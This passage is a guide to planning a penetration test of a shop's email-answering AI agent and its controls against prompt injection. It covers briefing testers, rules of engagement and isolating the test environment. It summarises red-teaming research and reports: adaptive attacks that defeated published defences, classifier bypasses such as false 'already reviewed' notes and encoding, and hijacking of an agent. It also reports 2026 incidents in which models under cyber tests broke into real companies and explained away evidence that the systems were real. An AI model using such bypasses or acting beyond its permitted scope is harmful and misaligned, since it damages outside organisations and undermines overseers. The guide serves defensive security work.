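The OWASP AI Exchange also divides penetration tests of agents into four layers, but its layers are the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. Unlike the *AI Testing Guide*, it has a separate layer for tools and none for data. A supplier who promises to cover "all four OWASP layers" could mean either set, so the contract should name the document and its version.

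The AI Exchange's advice on systems that retrieve documents reveals two more gaps in the shop's plan. It recommends checking that a deleted document also disappears from the search index. If it doesn't, the agent could still follow a malicious help article after the shop deletes it, so the shop adds this check to the T4 row. The guide also points out that software for reading PDFs can have ordinary security flaws, which a malicious PDF could exploit. The shop's reviewers had considered only the risk of instructions inside a PDF.

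### Leaving things out

For each exclusion, the shop writes down the reason, what it relies on instead of testing, and who accepted the decision. If it writes only "out of scope", a later reader cannot tell whether the shop judged the risk small, lacked permission to test it, or forgot about it.

T6, tampering with the provider's model, is the largest exclusion. Testing that model would need the provider's consent, so the shop relies on the provider's contractual promise to protect the model and report any tampering. The contract entitles the shop to be told about tampering and perhaps to claim compensation, but it doesn't stop a tampered model from making a harmful tool request. The handwritten requests planned under T1 still test the shop's own defences against such requests, so the test covers some of the consequences of tampering.

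The shop makes three smaller exclusions:

- The tester will not send thousands of emails from many addresses. The attack would get past C6, and the shop would pay the provider for every email the agent read. The shop records the weakness as an open item.
- The tester will not measure how often C1 catches instructions in photographs, because C1 doesn't check photographs. He may still use one to attack the agent, since C4 ought to stop the theft of another customer's order whether or not C1 sees the instructions.
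- Flaws in the PDF reader belong to a separate test of the shop's servers, due before release. The shop accepts this only after finding the PDF reader named in the scope of the other test.

Excluding the PDF reader has a drawback. The AI Exchange recommends combining conventional security testing with AI testing, and separate testers may each find half of an attack without noticing that the halves fit together. So the shop arranges for each tester to read the other's report.

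### Threats missing from the model

The main objection to this procedure is that a test planned from a threat model will miss whatever the people who wrote the model missed. If the shop's reviewers had overlooked the driver's note, the coverage table would have looked just as complete.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how much people miss when they use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to apply STRIDE to the design of a digital publishing system for newspapers. The researchers decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports against them. They calculated precision, the share of a team's listed threats that were correct, and recall, the share of the applicable threats that the team found.

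In the first two years, ten teams averaged a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.36, so a typical list was mostly right but left out almost two-thirds of the threats that applied. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls, and averaged a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

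The first ten teams spent an average of about 25 hours each. The researchers found no link between a team's hours and the number of correct threats it found, and they had the impression that students didn't realise how much they had missed.

The participants were students, and professionals may do better. But the students had attended seven and a half hours of lectures, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of threat modelling training.

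A recall of 0.36 is good evidence that threat lists are incomplete, but a poor estimate of how much danger the missing threats pose. The researchers counted every applicable threat in the catalogue equally, so a team lost as much for omitting a trivial threat as for omitting a disastrous one. The shop's reviewers could miss two-thirds of such a list and still have the threats that matter most. But the researchers could not count threats missing from the catalogue, which predates prompt injection.

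The technique people use also affects which threats they find. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each was feasible. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A list made by considering risk first is more useful for choosing what to test, even if it is shorter.

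### How much testers differ

Testers have blind spots too, so letting them look beyond the list may not catch everything left off it. Lin and colleagues asked ten cybersecurity professionals to attack a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each worked for up to ten hours over four days. Together they found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities, but each person found only 3 to 13.

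Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities. Most of the others were each found by only one or two people. All ten participants found at least one critical vulnerability, so a university that had hired just one of them would have received a report containing at least one, but would have had little idea what the other nine might have added. Time spent actively typing did not correlate with success.

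The shop should probably expect smaller differences between testers than these numbers show. Ten hours is very little time to test 8,000 machines, so people may have found different things because they looked in different places. The researchers note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The shop's agent has only one mailbox and a handful of tools, so two good testers would overlap more in what they find.

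Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same network, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a system they had built. Eight of the ten professionals got control of a Windows machine through a web page for managing it remotely. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults in the page and moved on. None of the ten people got into an old server, because their browsers would not open its outdated login page. Both versions of ARTEMIS used the command line, ignored the certificate warning and broke in. The models inside ARTEMIS date from 2025, so newer ones may not have the same weaknesses, but testers with different tools still tend to overlook different things.

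The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each one at least once. One was a mail server that let anyone send properly signed email without logging in. ARTEMIS found this with each of the three most detailed hints, but with the two vaguest it submitted other flaws instead. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising what to look for, not carrying out the attack.

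This result comes from one AI agent with one attempt at each level, but it supports spending most of the testing time on listed threats. A tester told to "try the email system" may report the first three faults he sees. If he follows the T1 row instead, he will try to forge a sender, and the shop will learn whether the assumption behind C2 and C4 holds.

### Reserved time and a second list

To look for threats that its reviewers missed, the shop can use the three days of open exploration, when the tester may attack anything the rules permit. It can also have the tester draft a threat list before reading the shop's.

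Exploration gets only three of the eleven days of attacks, even though the reviewers could have missed most of the threats, because the listed tests also show whether C1 to C6 work. The shop needs to know that to decide whether to release the agent. Exploration can turn up a serious flaw, but if it doesn't, the shop learns little about any particular control. The listed threats are also the ones the reviewers thought of first, which makes them a reasonable guess at what an attacker will think of first.

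Reserved time has two weaknesses. Listed tests overrun, and the unplanned days are the easiest to take from, so the contract should state that the tester may not use them to finish the list. By the ninth day, the tester has also spent more than a week thinking in the shop's terms. Lin and colleagues found little overlap between professionals, so the shop would probably do better to give some of the exploration to a second person, even though this would take extra set-up time. An AI agent could also do some of it. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with the researchers' figure of $60 an hour for a professional. Someone would have to check its reports, though, because 18% of one version's submissions and 45% of the other's were invalid.

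A second threat list takes less work, and some evidence suggests it would help. Scandariato and colleagues looked at the threats that teams missed in two categories, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no particular threat that the teams kept missing. If two lists each had a recall of 0.36 and their omissions were unrelated, together they would cover 59% of the applicable threats, because both would miss 41% (0.64 × 0.64). The real gain would be smaller because omissions are partly related. For example, the teams as a group did worst on denial of service.

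The tester drafts his own list of threats before he reads the shop's six, because reading them first would make it hard to think of others. The shop gives him the data-flow diagram but not the threats or controls, and sets aside the first half-day of exploration for the draft. He starts with what would hurt the shop most, as the participants in the risk-first group did, and works back to how someone might cause it.

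The invented tester writes down eight attacks, four of which match the shop's. One of the others starts with the shop's mail software, which files an incoming email under an existing ticket if the subject line contains that ticket's number. A stranger who guesses a number can therefore add text to a customer's ticket. C4 would release her orders, because the ticket is hers, and C2 would send the reply to her. But nothing yet removes external images from replies, so her details could still leak to the stranger through an image. The reviewers had recorded the missing image control under a different attack and had not connected it to this one. The shop adds this route to the T1 row.

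The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many threats are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. In the same way, multiplying the shop's six threats by the tester's eight and dividing by the four they share gives an estimated total of 12. The two lists contain ten different threats, so perhaps two remain unlisted. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be wrong, and it is likely to be too low because attacks that are obvious to one person are often obvious to the other.

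The shop has two and a half days left for exploration. It spends one on the tester's four new attacks and leaves the rest unplanned. If only one of the tester's eight attacks had matched the shop's list, the same calculation would have given a total of 48 threats. That number would mean little, but with so few matches the shop should have reopened its design review before spending eight days on the list.

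## What to tell the tester about the controls

The shop withholds its list of threats and controls from the tester until he has drafted his own. After that, it could let him discover the controls by attacking them, describe them to him, or give him the code. The choice affects what the results can prove, so the shop should decide before signing the contract.

### How much the tester knows

*Penetration Testing Guidance* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015), which is for businesses that handle card payments, defines three types of test by how much the customer tells the tester beforehand. The customer gives no information in a black-box test, partial details in a grey-box test, and may give full details in a white-box test. NCC Group also calls black-box and white-box tests "uninformed" and "informed".

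NCC's terms are less likely to cause confusion when the system being tested is an AI, because AI researchers use "white-box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) uses it for access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and calls access to documents, code and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box". The shop can give its tester documents and code, but only the provider has the model's weights. A contract that promised a "white-box test" could lead the tester to expect the weights as well.

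Telling the tester about the controls is also separate from giving him access. *Penetration testing*, from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, describes a grey-box tester as someone who has a user account and imitates a disgruntled employee. At the shop, the tester needs a staff login to attempt T4, the planted help article, whether or not anyone tells him that two people review each article.

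Suppose the tester knows nothing about the controls and emails the agent a question, with hidden text asking for another customer's order. The agent's reply answers only the question. The tester can't tell from this reply whether the model disregarded the hidden text, or obeyed it and requested the order but C4, the record filter, returned nothing.

| What the tester knows | If an attack works | If every attack fails |
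|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Someone with similar skill could do the same without inside help | He may have run out of time, and he can't tell which control stopped him |
| The diagram and what each control should do | The weakness is real, though an outsider might need longer to find it | The controls withstood the attacks he tried, but the code may contain flaws he had no reason to look for |
| The code and settings as well | The weakness is real, but the result doesn't show how soon an outsider would find it | This is the strongest evidence that the controls work, for that version and that amount of effort |

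If a tester who hasn't been told about the controls succeeds, the result is hard to dismiss. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum an AI auditor needs, partly because the answers show how the system behaves in practice. But the shop also wants to know whether C1 to C6 do what their owners claim, and a failed attempt by an uninformed tester gives almost no evidence about that.

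### The claim and the code

Telling the tester what a control should do is different from showing them how the developers built it. A tester who has read the claim for C2, the reply-address control, knows that a reply that reaches any address except the one that opened the ticket would disprove it.

The code may show the tester how to make a control fail. Suppose the tool overwrites the "To" line of each reply but doesn't change any "Cc" line the model writes. An attacker could then plant a help article containing an instruction to copy him in on every reply. A tester who knew only what the control is supposed to do might think of trying the "Cc" line, but with the code he would see the gap in minutes. He would still have to send the email, because another part of the software might remove the line.

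For C1, the injection filter, it helps to tell the tester which classifier the shop runs, the score above which the software withholds an email, and the score of each email he sends. With the scores, he can see whether rewording an attack has brought it closer to getting through, whereas an outsider sees only whether the agent replies.

The shop gives its tester both the claims and the code. With only the claims, he could still test every control, but he would be more likely to miss a flaw like the one in the "Cc" line.

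### What the briefing contains

The briefing document has a row for each control. This is the row for C2, with its items listed vertically to show why the tester needs each one.

| Item | Why the tester needs it | Entry for C2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | To know what would disprove it | The email tool sends replies only to the address that opened the ticket, whatever address the model writes |
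| Location | To send requests straight to the control | In the email tool on the shop's server, between the model's request and the outgoing email |
| Version | To tie the result to the software he attacked | Email tool, release 2.3 |
| State | To know whether there is anything to attack | Switched on; an engineer triggered it three days before the test |
| Known weaknesses | To avoid spending time rediscovering them | An attacker who opens the ticket himself receives the reply. The tool does not check what a reply contains or remove external images. Nobody has checked whether the ticket's address comes from the "From" line or the "Reply-To" line |
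| Off switch | To see what happens without the control | Turn off "reply lock" in the test copy; the tool then uses the address the model writes |
| Logs | To see what the control did | The email log shows the address the model wrote and the address the tool used |

The tester can use the log to tell whether the model never wrote his address, or wrote it and C2 replaced it. In the second case, the model followed his instruction and only C2 prevented the leak.

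The off switches let the tester test controls that sit behind other controls. If C1 catches 95 of every 100 injections, only five reach the model and can test C4. With C1 off, all 100 reach the model. He then turns C1 back on, because the shop also needs to know how the controls perform together.

Most of the briefing already exists. The claims and limits come from the control plan, and the version and state come from the engineer's comparison of the design with the build. In similar advice to organisations that take card payments, the North Carolina Office of the State Controller lists documents that the card industry's rules already require and that a tester can use, such as the network diagram, the last penetration test's results, and the threats and vulnerabilities identified in the annual review.

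Owners may hesitate to write down known weaknesses. Scott's *Getting to the right depth* (2020), written for the testing company Context, advises customers to fix them before the test or tell the testers about them, so that nobody spends paid time finding them again. For example, if the shop's engineer can answer the open question about the "Reply-To" line by reading the code for ten minutes, she should do so before the tester arrives.

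### Claims to disprove

The briefing describes how each control is expected to behave, but it is not evidence that the control works. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. The tester has to observe the actual behaviour himself, and if he runs out of time before reaching C5, the shop must record C5 as untested.

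He therefore starts each control's tests by checking that the control is there. A missing control is a finding even if he never manages to exploit the gap. Suppose C6, the rate limit, is still switched off when he arrives, although the briefing lists it as on. He should report this the same day. The shop can turn it back on at once, but it also has to find out why its records were wrong again, because the same fault could affect the other rows.

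This rule also protects the tester if a control owner makes the common mistake of calling it cheating to use the known weaknesses in the briefing. Those weaknesses mark the limits of each control's claim, and the tester is entitled to attack from outside those limits. A photographed instruction that gets past C1 doesn't disprove C1's claim, which excludes photographs, but it does disprove C4's if it leads to the release of another customer's order.

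### Why telling him usually pays

The shop is paying for 15 days. Jisc recommends that most organisations give the tester full information "since you are paying for time". The PCI Security Standards Council considers informed and partly informed tests more accurate and thorough than uninformed tests, and notes that uninformed tests may also cost more. In NIST's catalogue of security controls, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a standard penetration test includes a prior analysis based on full knowledge of the system.

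Scarfone and colleagues point out that attackers can take whatever time they need, while a lack of time often limits what a test covers. An attacker could email the shop's agent a few times a week for a year and gradually work out what C1 catches. Telling the tester this on the first day makes up for some of the difference, though he still has less time to use the information.

A further reason comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, with only the key kept secret. The same reasoning applies to C2, because an employee might take its code to a new job. If reading the code is enough to defeat C2, the shop needs to know before release. The shop can still keep passwords and encryption keys from the tester, because it can change those quickly after a leak, while redesigning a control takes much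 longer.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting their attacks to each defence (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer forbids.

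The developers of most of the 12 defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers. But defence developers often test against a fixed collection of old attacks, or run general-purpose attack software without adjusting it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. In their search method, one language model wrote a possible attack, the researchers' software tried it on the defended system, and a second model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model received the scores and outputs of selected earlier attempts and wrote new ones, for up to 800 tries. In another method, the researchers also trained the attacking model as it made attempts, and gave it the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

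| Type of defence | Number tested | Cases in which adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | About 95% or more for each |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | About 90% or more for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Every case for one, 95% for the other |

In the search experiments, Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a success once the search found one attack that worked, however many had failed before it, so the percentages don't mean that nine emails in ten would get through. The search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. All 12 still did poorly at stopping a determined attacker from eventually finding a way in.

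Attacks on one defence, MELON, succeeded more often with knowledge of its design. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON concludes that an injection in the content caused it. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any information about it. When the researchers supplied full details of MELON's design and code, the search soon found an attack that told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising. It then succeeded in 95% of cases. This comparison covers only one defence on one model, but it suggests that keeping MELON's design secret would have given little protection.

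More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The organisers didn't tell them which defences they faced, or whether there were any. The contestants and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

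The paper recommends that companies give human testers details of every defence, although its own contestants managed without those details. But the contest had hundreds of people trying different ideas, and the shop has only one tester. Telling him about the controls is an easy way to make up for some of that difference.

C1's 95% catch rate comes from 400 stored attacks, the kind of fixed collection that misled the developers of the 12 defences. In the same experiments, fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the shop still needs to test C1 against attacks written to get past it.

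The results apply much less to C2 and C4. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such designs. C2 and C4 differ from those designs, but they too limit what an attacker gains by fooling the model.

### Government testers with inside information

OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers far more than a briefing. On 12 September 2025, each company described its work with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

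OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, its internal policy guidance, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off certain protections so the testers could examine parts of the system separately, and stopped its software from banning their accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

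Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to its classifiers, which are filters meant to catch jailbreaks. The testers received several versions of the system, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the easiest version and adapt it step by step. Anthropic also gave them live classifier scores and documents on the system's design and known vulnerabilities. It says the documents helped testers choose valuable areas "rather than searching blindly". The testers found that they could get text past an early classifier by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it. Another attack, which disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

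CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how such knowledge can help testers connect separate flaws. Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand the design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two conventional software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

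The British institute's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms CAISI's part but adds little about access. All the accounts of these tests come from participants, and none compares the results with those of a team without inside information, so they can't show how many of the flaws such a team would have missed.

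They do show what useful access looks like. The shop doesn't have the resources for months of meetings with specialists, but it can copy the off switches, the records of known weaknesses and the live scores. These help a single tester more than a long design document he has no time to read.

### What disclosure can spoil

Testers who read a list of controls may anchor on it and stop looking for routes that avoid those controls. No control checks who adds text to a ticket, so none of the six rows in the shop's briefing covers the attack in which a stranger guesses a ticket number. The shop's tester thought of that attack before he read the briefing, but a tester who started with the briefing could work through all six rows and never try it. Known weaknesses probably anchor testers more than claims do, since each weakness suggests an easy first attack.

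The risk that the briefing will anchor the tester is a good reason to control when he reads it, but a weak reason to withhold it. He has already written his own threat list, and the contract reserves some of his time for attacks that appear on neither list. A tester who hasn't been briefed is also steered by his habits, such as starting with whatever worked in his last test.

A second objection is that an informed test no longer resembles an outsider's attack. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would lack the access the institute had in their collaboration, and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. A manager who reads only that "the tester stole a customer's order" may therefore overestimate the immediate danger. For each successful attack, the shop's tester writes down which parts of the briefing he used and how an outsider might learn the same thing. If he used the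 classifier's scores, he repeats the attack without them. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results.

An informed tester can still measure detection if the staff aren't expecting him, because that depends mainly on what the staff know. Scarfone and colleagues call a test covert when senior management has approved it but the IT staff don't know about it. Covert tests give a better picture of everyday security, but they don't test every control, and they are slow and costly because the testers have to avoid attention.

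Jisc recommends switching off intrusion detection during a test, or exempting the tester from it, and testing detection separately. This prevents an alarm from cutting the test short, but it also loses information. OpenAI kept more of that information by disabling bans but leaving the moderation flags on. By the end of the collaboration, the British institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop an attack that evaded the whole system, and they triggered many flags while developing it. OpenAI could reasonably infer that an ordinary user doing the same would probably be banned before succeeding.

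The shop can do the same. C1 passes suspicious emails to staff, so the tester counts how many it withholds before one gets through, and the shop checks whether anyone in customer support reports the suspicious emails. The shop doesn't warn the support team beforehand because, as Jisc points out, people who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards.

Finally, the briefing could leak and save an attacker a lot of work, so the shop gives it only to named people, leaves out passwords and customer data, and makes sure the off switches exist only in the test copy. The contract sets a date for deleting the briefing and states whether the tester may paste it into an outside AI service, since many testers now use one. C1's scores and sample attacks need the most care, because an attacker could practise against them. If a leaked description of C2 would be enough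 to defeat it, the shop should fix C2.

### An uninformed day before the briefing

The shop can get some of the benefits of both kinds of test by running an uninformed stage and then an informed one. The order matters because a tester can't forget what he has read. Scarfone and colleagues give the same reason for usually testing from outside an organisation before testing from inside, especially when the same people do both.

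The shop had a day and a half of unplanned exploration at the end of its schedule. It moves one day of that to the start, before the tester sees even the data-flow diagram, and gives him an ordinary email account and the shop's public website. The next morning he receives the diagram and drafts his threat list, and only after that he opens the briefing. Scott recommends giving testers such documents before the test so that they have time to read them. The shop therefore reserves half a day of its two set-up days for that reading.

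On the uninformed day, the invented tester sends 30 emails. The agent answers 22 within a minute, and a member of staff answers the other eight several hours later. He guesses that a filter is passing suspicious emails to staff. By evening he has also noticed that instructions in photographs never cause a delay, so the filter probably doesn't check photographs. He hasn't obtained any customer data.

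He could have learned both facts in less than a minute from C1's row in the briefing, so keeping him uninformed for most of a 15-day test would be hard to justify. But the shop now knows that an outsider can find C1's largest blind spot in a day, so it can't count on attackers overlooking it. It also knows that the support staff answered eight odd emails from one person without telling anyone. His failure to reach customer data proves very little, and the shop shouldn't cite it as evidence that C4 works.

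The move also leaves only half a day of unplanned time at the end, when the tester understands the system best. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on further analysis of flaws that had first looked useless, and the shop's tester will have less chance to do such analysis. A second person could do the uninformed day instead, which would keep the late exploration but add another set of accounts, another contract and another report.

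One day of testing without inside knowledge is a reasonable compromise for a shop whose agent will answer email from anyone. If the agent served only employees, an attacker would probably start with some inside knowledge, and the shop could skip that day. If the shop mainly wanted to know whether its staff would notice an attack, it should buy a longer covert test, even though some controls would go untested.

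## Permission, test environment and stopping rules

The shop and the testing company sign rules of engagement, because the briefing describes the controls but doesn't authorise anyone to attack them. The rules set out what testers may attack, how and when, and when they must stop. The tester needs them before his uninformed day, so the shop puts the list of internal components in a sealed annex, which he opens the next morning along with the data-flow diagram.

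### What the rules contain

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Targets | The test copy of the agent, with its mailbox, tools and false records |
| Forbidden targets | The live shop, real customers' records, the provider's servers and anything not listed as a target |
| Authority | The shop's managing director signs for every system on the list |
| Other companies | Written consent from the model's provider, the hosting company and the payment company |
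| Dates | 2 to 19 November 2026, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and one retest day in December |
| Contacts | The shop's engineer and the lead tester, each with a deputy; the head of customer support knows about the test, but her team doesn't |
| Data | The testing company encrypts its evidence and deletes it 90 days after the report |
| Spending | At most £500 on calls to the model |

Nobody can foresee everything a tester will come across, so the safest default is to forbid whatever the list leaves out. If the tester finds a tool that isn't listed, he asks the engineer to add it in writing, which should take minutes. Penetration test guidance from FedRAMP (2022), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, applies the same default by requiring testers to have explicit, documented permission for each system.

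The signature matters because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime in Britain. Whoever signs must have authority over the systems listed. A support manager couldn't authorise an attack on an order database that another department runs.

FedRAMP also requires start and end times for each period of testing, and a technical contact and a deputy for each part of the system. Exact times help the shop tell the tester's emails from a real attacker's. The contacts matter more than usual here because the support team hasn't been warned about the test, and someone on it might call the police.

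Testers under FedRAMP's rules must tell senior managers about a critical vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and must mask sensitive data in the report so that readers can't recover it. The shop's fake records reduce the risk of exposing real data, but the tester might still capture a real employee's password.

Software needs to enforce the spending limit, because a faulty script could run up a large bill overnight. The shop's software stops calling the model once spending reaches £500.

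### Consent from the provider and other companies

The shop can't give permission to attack systems it rents. FedRAMP makes the system's owner responsible for getting approval from hosting companies and other third parties before testing starts.

Model providers' terms on security testing differ and can change, so the shop reads its provider's current terms and writes to ask about anything unclear. Its request lists the account, dates, testers' names, kinds of attack and likely number of calls, and asks whether the provider's automatic systems could suspend the account. OpenAI turned off automatic bans for government testers, but a small customer can't expect the same. The shop tests from a separate account with identical settings, so that a suspension wouldn't interrupt its other work.

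The invented provider allows prompt injection tests sent through the shop's own agent. It refuses load tests, and it counts very long attachments as load tests along with floods of email. The 0.6 days set aside for T5 therefore go to unplanned exploration at the end, which grows from 0.5 to 1.1 days. An engineer can still check that C6 is back on by sending 21 emails with the model disconnected, because the mail software enforces the limit. That check won't show how much a flood would cost or how much it would slow the agent, so T5 stays marked as untested.

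Under FedRAMP's guidance, testers must justify every omitted attack in both the test plan and the report, and they may rate an owner's refusal to allow an attack as a high-risk finding. This rule is sensible even when the refusal is reasonable, because the shop is still exposed to T5 if its provider refuses to allow the test.

A test can also affect people who haven't given permission. If the tester forges an email from a made-up customer, the address might belong to a stranger, who would receive any bounced mail. The shop therefore registers two domains for its made-up customers and lets the tester forge email only from those. Only one of them publishes the records that help mail servers detect forged senders.

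### Matching the test copy to the release

FedRAMP requires its main tests of customer access to run on the live system, because development and test environments are "rarely identical" to it. It expects a live system to withstand the test. The shop hasn't opened its agent to customers, so it can build the test copy from the files it plans to release, with the same model version, standing instructions, tools, filters and permissions.

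The test environment deliberately differs from the system to be deployed in four ways: it has fake customer records, a payment system that moves no money, off switches for the controls, and live scores from C1. An engineer compares the settings of the two versions, and any other difference is a mistake.

| Difference in the test copy (invented) | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| A different version of the model | Attack success rates may not apply to the release; direct tests of C2 and C4 still count |
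| An extra warning about hidden text in the standing instructions | The model may resist attacks that it would obey after release |
| C1 withholds emails at a lower score | Fewer attacks reach the model than would after release |
| No refund tool | T2 can't happen, whatever the model does |
| Records for only one customer | C4 appears to work because there is nobody else's order to release |
| A staff login with administrator rights | The tester may be able to publish a help article that an ordinary employee couldn't |

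All but the first and last of these differences make the agent look safer than it is. Such differences are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a control's owner will soon point out if a successful attack relied on an unrealistic login but has little reason to question a pass. The engineer should look first for anything that makes the test copy harder to attack than the release.

The false records should include several hundred invented customers, with orders, refunds and drivers' notes. Each customer's record should contain a unique phrase, so the tester can tell whose record has leaked. The false payment system must still hold refunds above £50 for approval so that the tester can test C3.

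The off switches add a risk because a developer could leave one in the release. On the retest day, before the shop loads any real customer's records, the tester therefore repeats at least one attack on each tested control in the release version.

### Test inputs that stay behind

Some attacks remain in the system after the tester finishes with them. A driver's note stays in the order record, an email stays in its ticket, and a planted help article may stay in the search index. Suppose the tester hides instructions in a driver's note on Tuesday and the agent ignores them. On Thursday he tries a different attack in an email about the same order, and the agent follows the instructions in Tuesday's note. He could conclude that the email worked, and the shop could then fix the wrong control.

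The shop saves a clean copy of the database, tickets and search index before the test, and restores it between groups of attacks. It stores the logs elsewhere so that restoring the system doesn't erase the evidence. The tester doesn't reset anything halfway through an attack spread over several emails, because the later emails depend on the earlier ones. Before the shop restores the search index, he must also check whether a deleted help article is still in it.

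Feedback data is harder to clean. Staff mark each email that C1 withholds as an attack or a false alarm, and the shop uses their answers to retrain C1. If the tester's emails join that training data, C1 may catch them in the retest only because it was trained on them, so the shop keeps them out until after the retest. The shop also asks whether the provider stores the text it receives or trains models on it, since the shop can't reset the provider's systems.

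The tester keeps a list of everything he plants and where. Before release, the engineer rebuilds the search index from the approved articles and checks the release for the text on that list.

### When tests reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The cases described here all involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds exercises to measure how well models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text.

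Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases that the company found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The prompts told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet, and the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look.

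A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. It also revised the company's July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

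Meta disclosed its case in August. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes Meta's statement that a set-up error by Irregular gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then broke into an outside service. After learning of this from Irregular, Meta opened an investigation and promised a full retrospective.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, one fictional target had the same name as a real company, which also happened in one of Anthropic's cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with its testing partner on changes to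 the partner's processes.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google didn't announce the incidents earlier because the model stopped each time, which Google took to mean that its safety checks had worked as intended. But the model stopped only after it had got into the companies' systems, when the barrier that should have kept it off the internet had already failed.

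Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused external tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities, then resumed them under new practices. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

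In its post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular outlines its measures so far and its plans for a white paper on secure testing. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objected that the post gave no dates, no named owners and no criteria that outsiders could use to verify the improvements. The shop's plan would have the same fault if it listed C6 as "fixed" without stating what should happen to the 21st email. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards and containment requirements.

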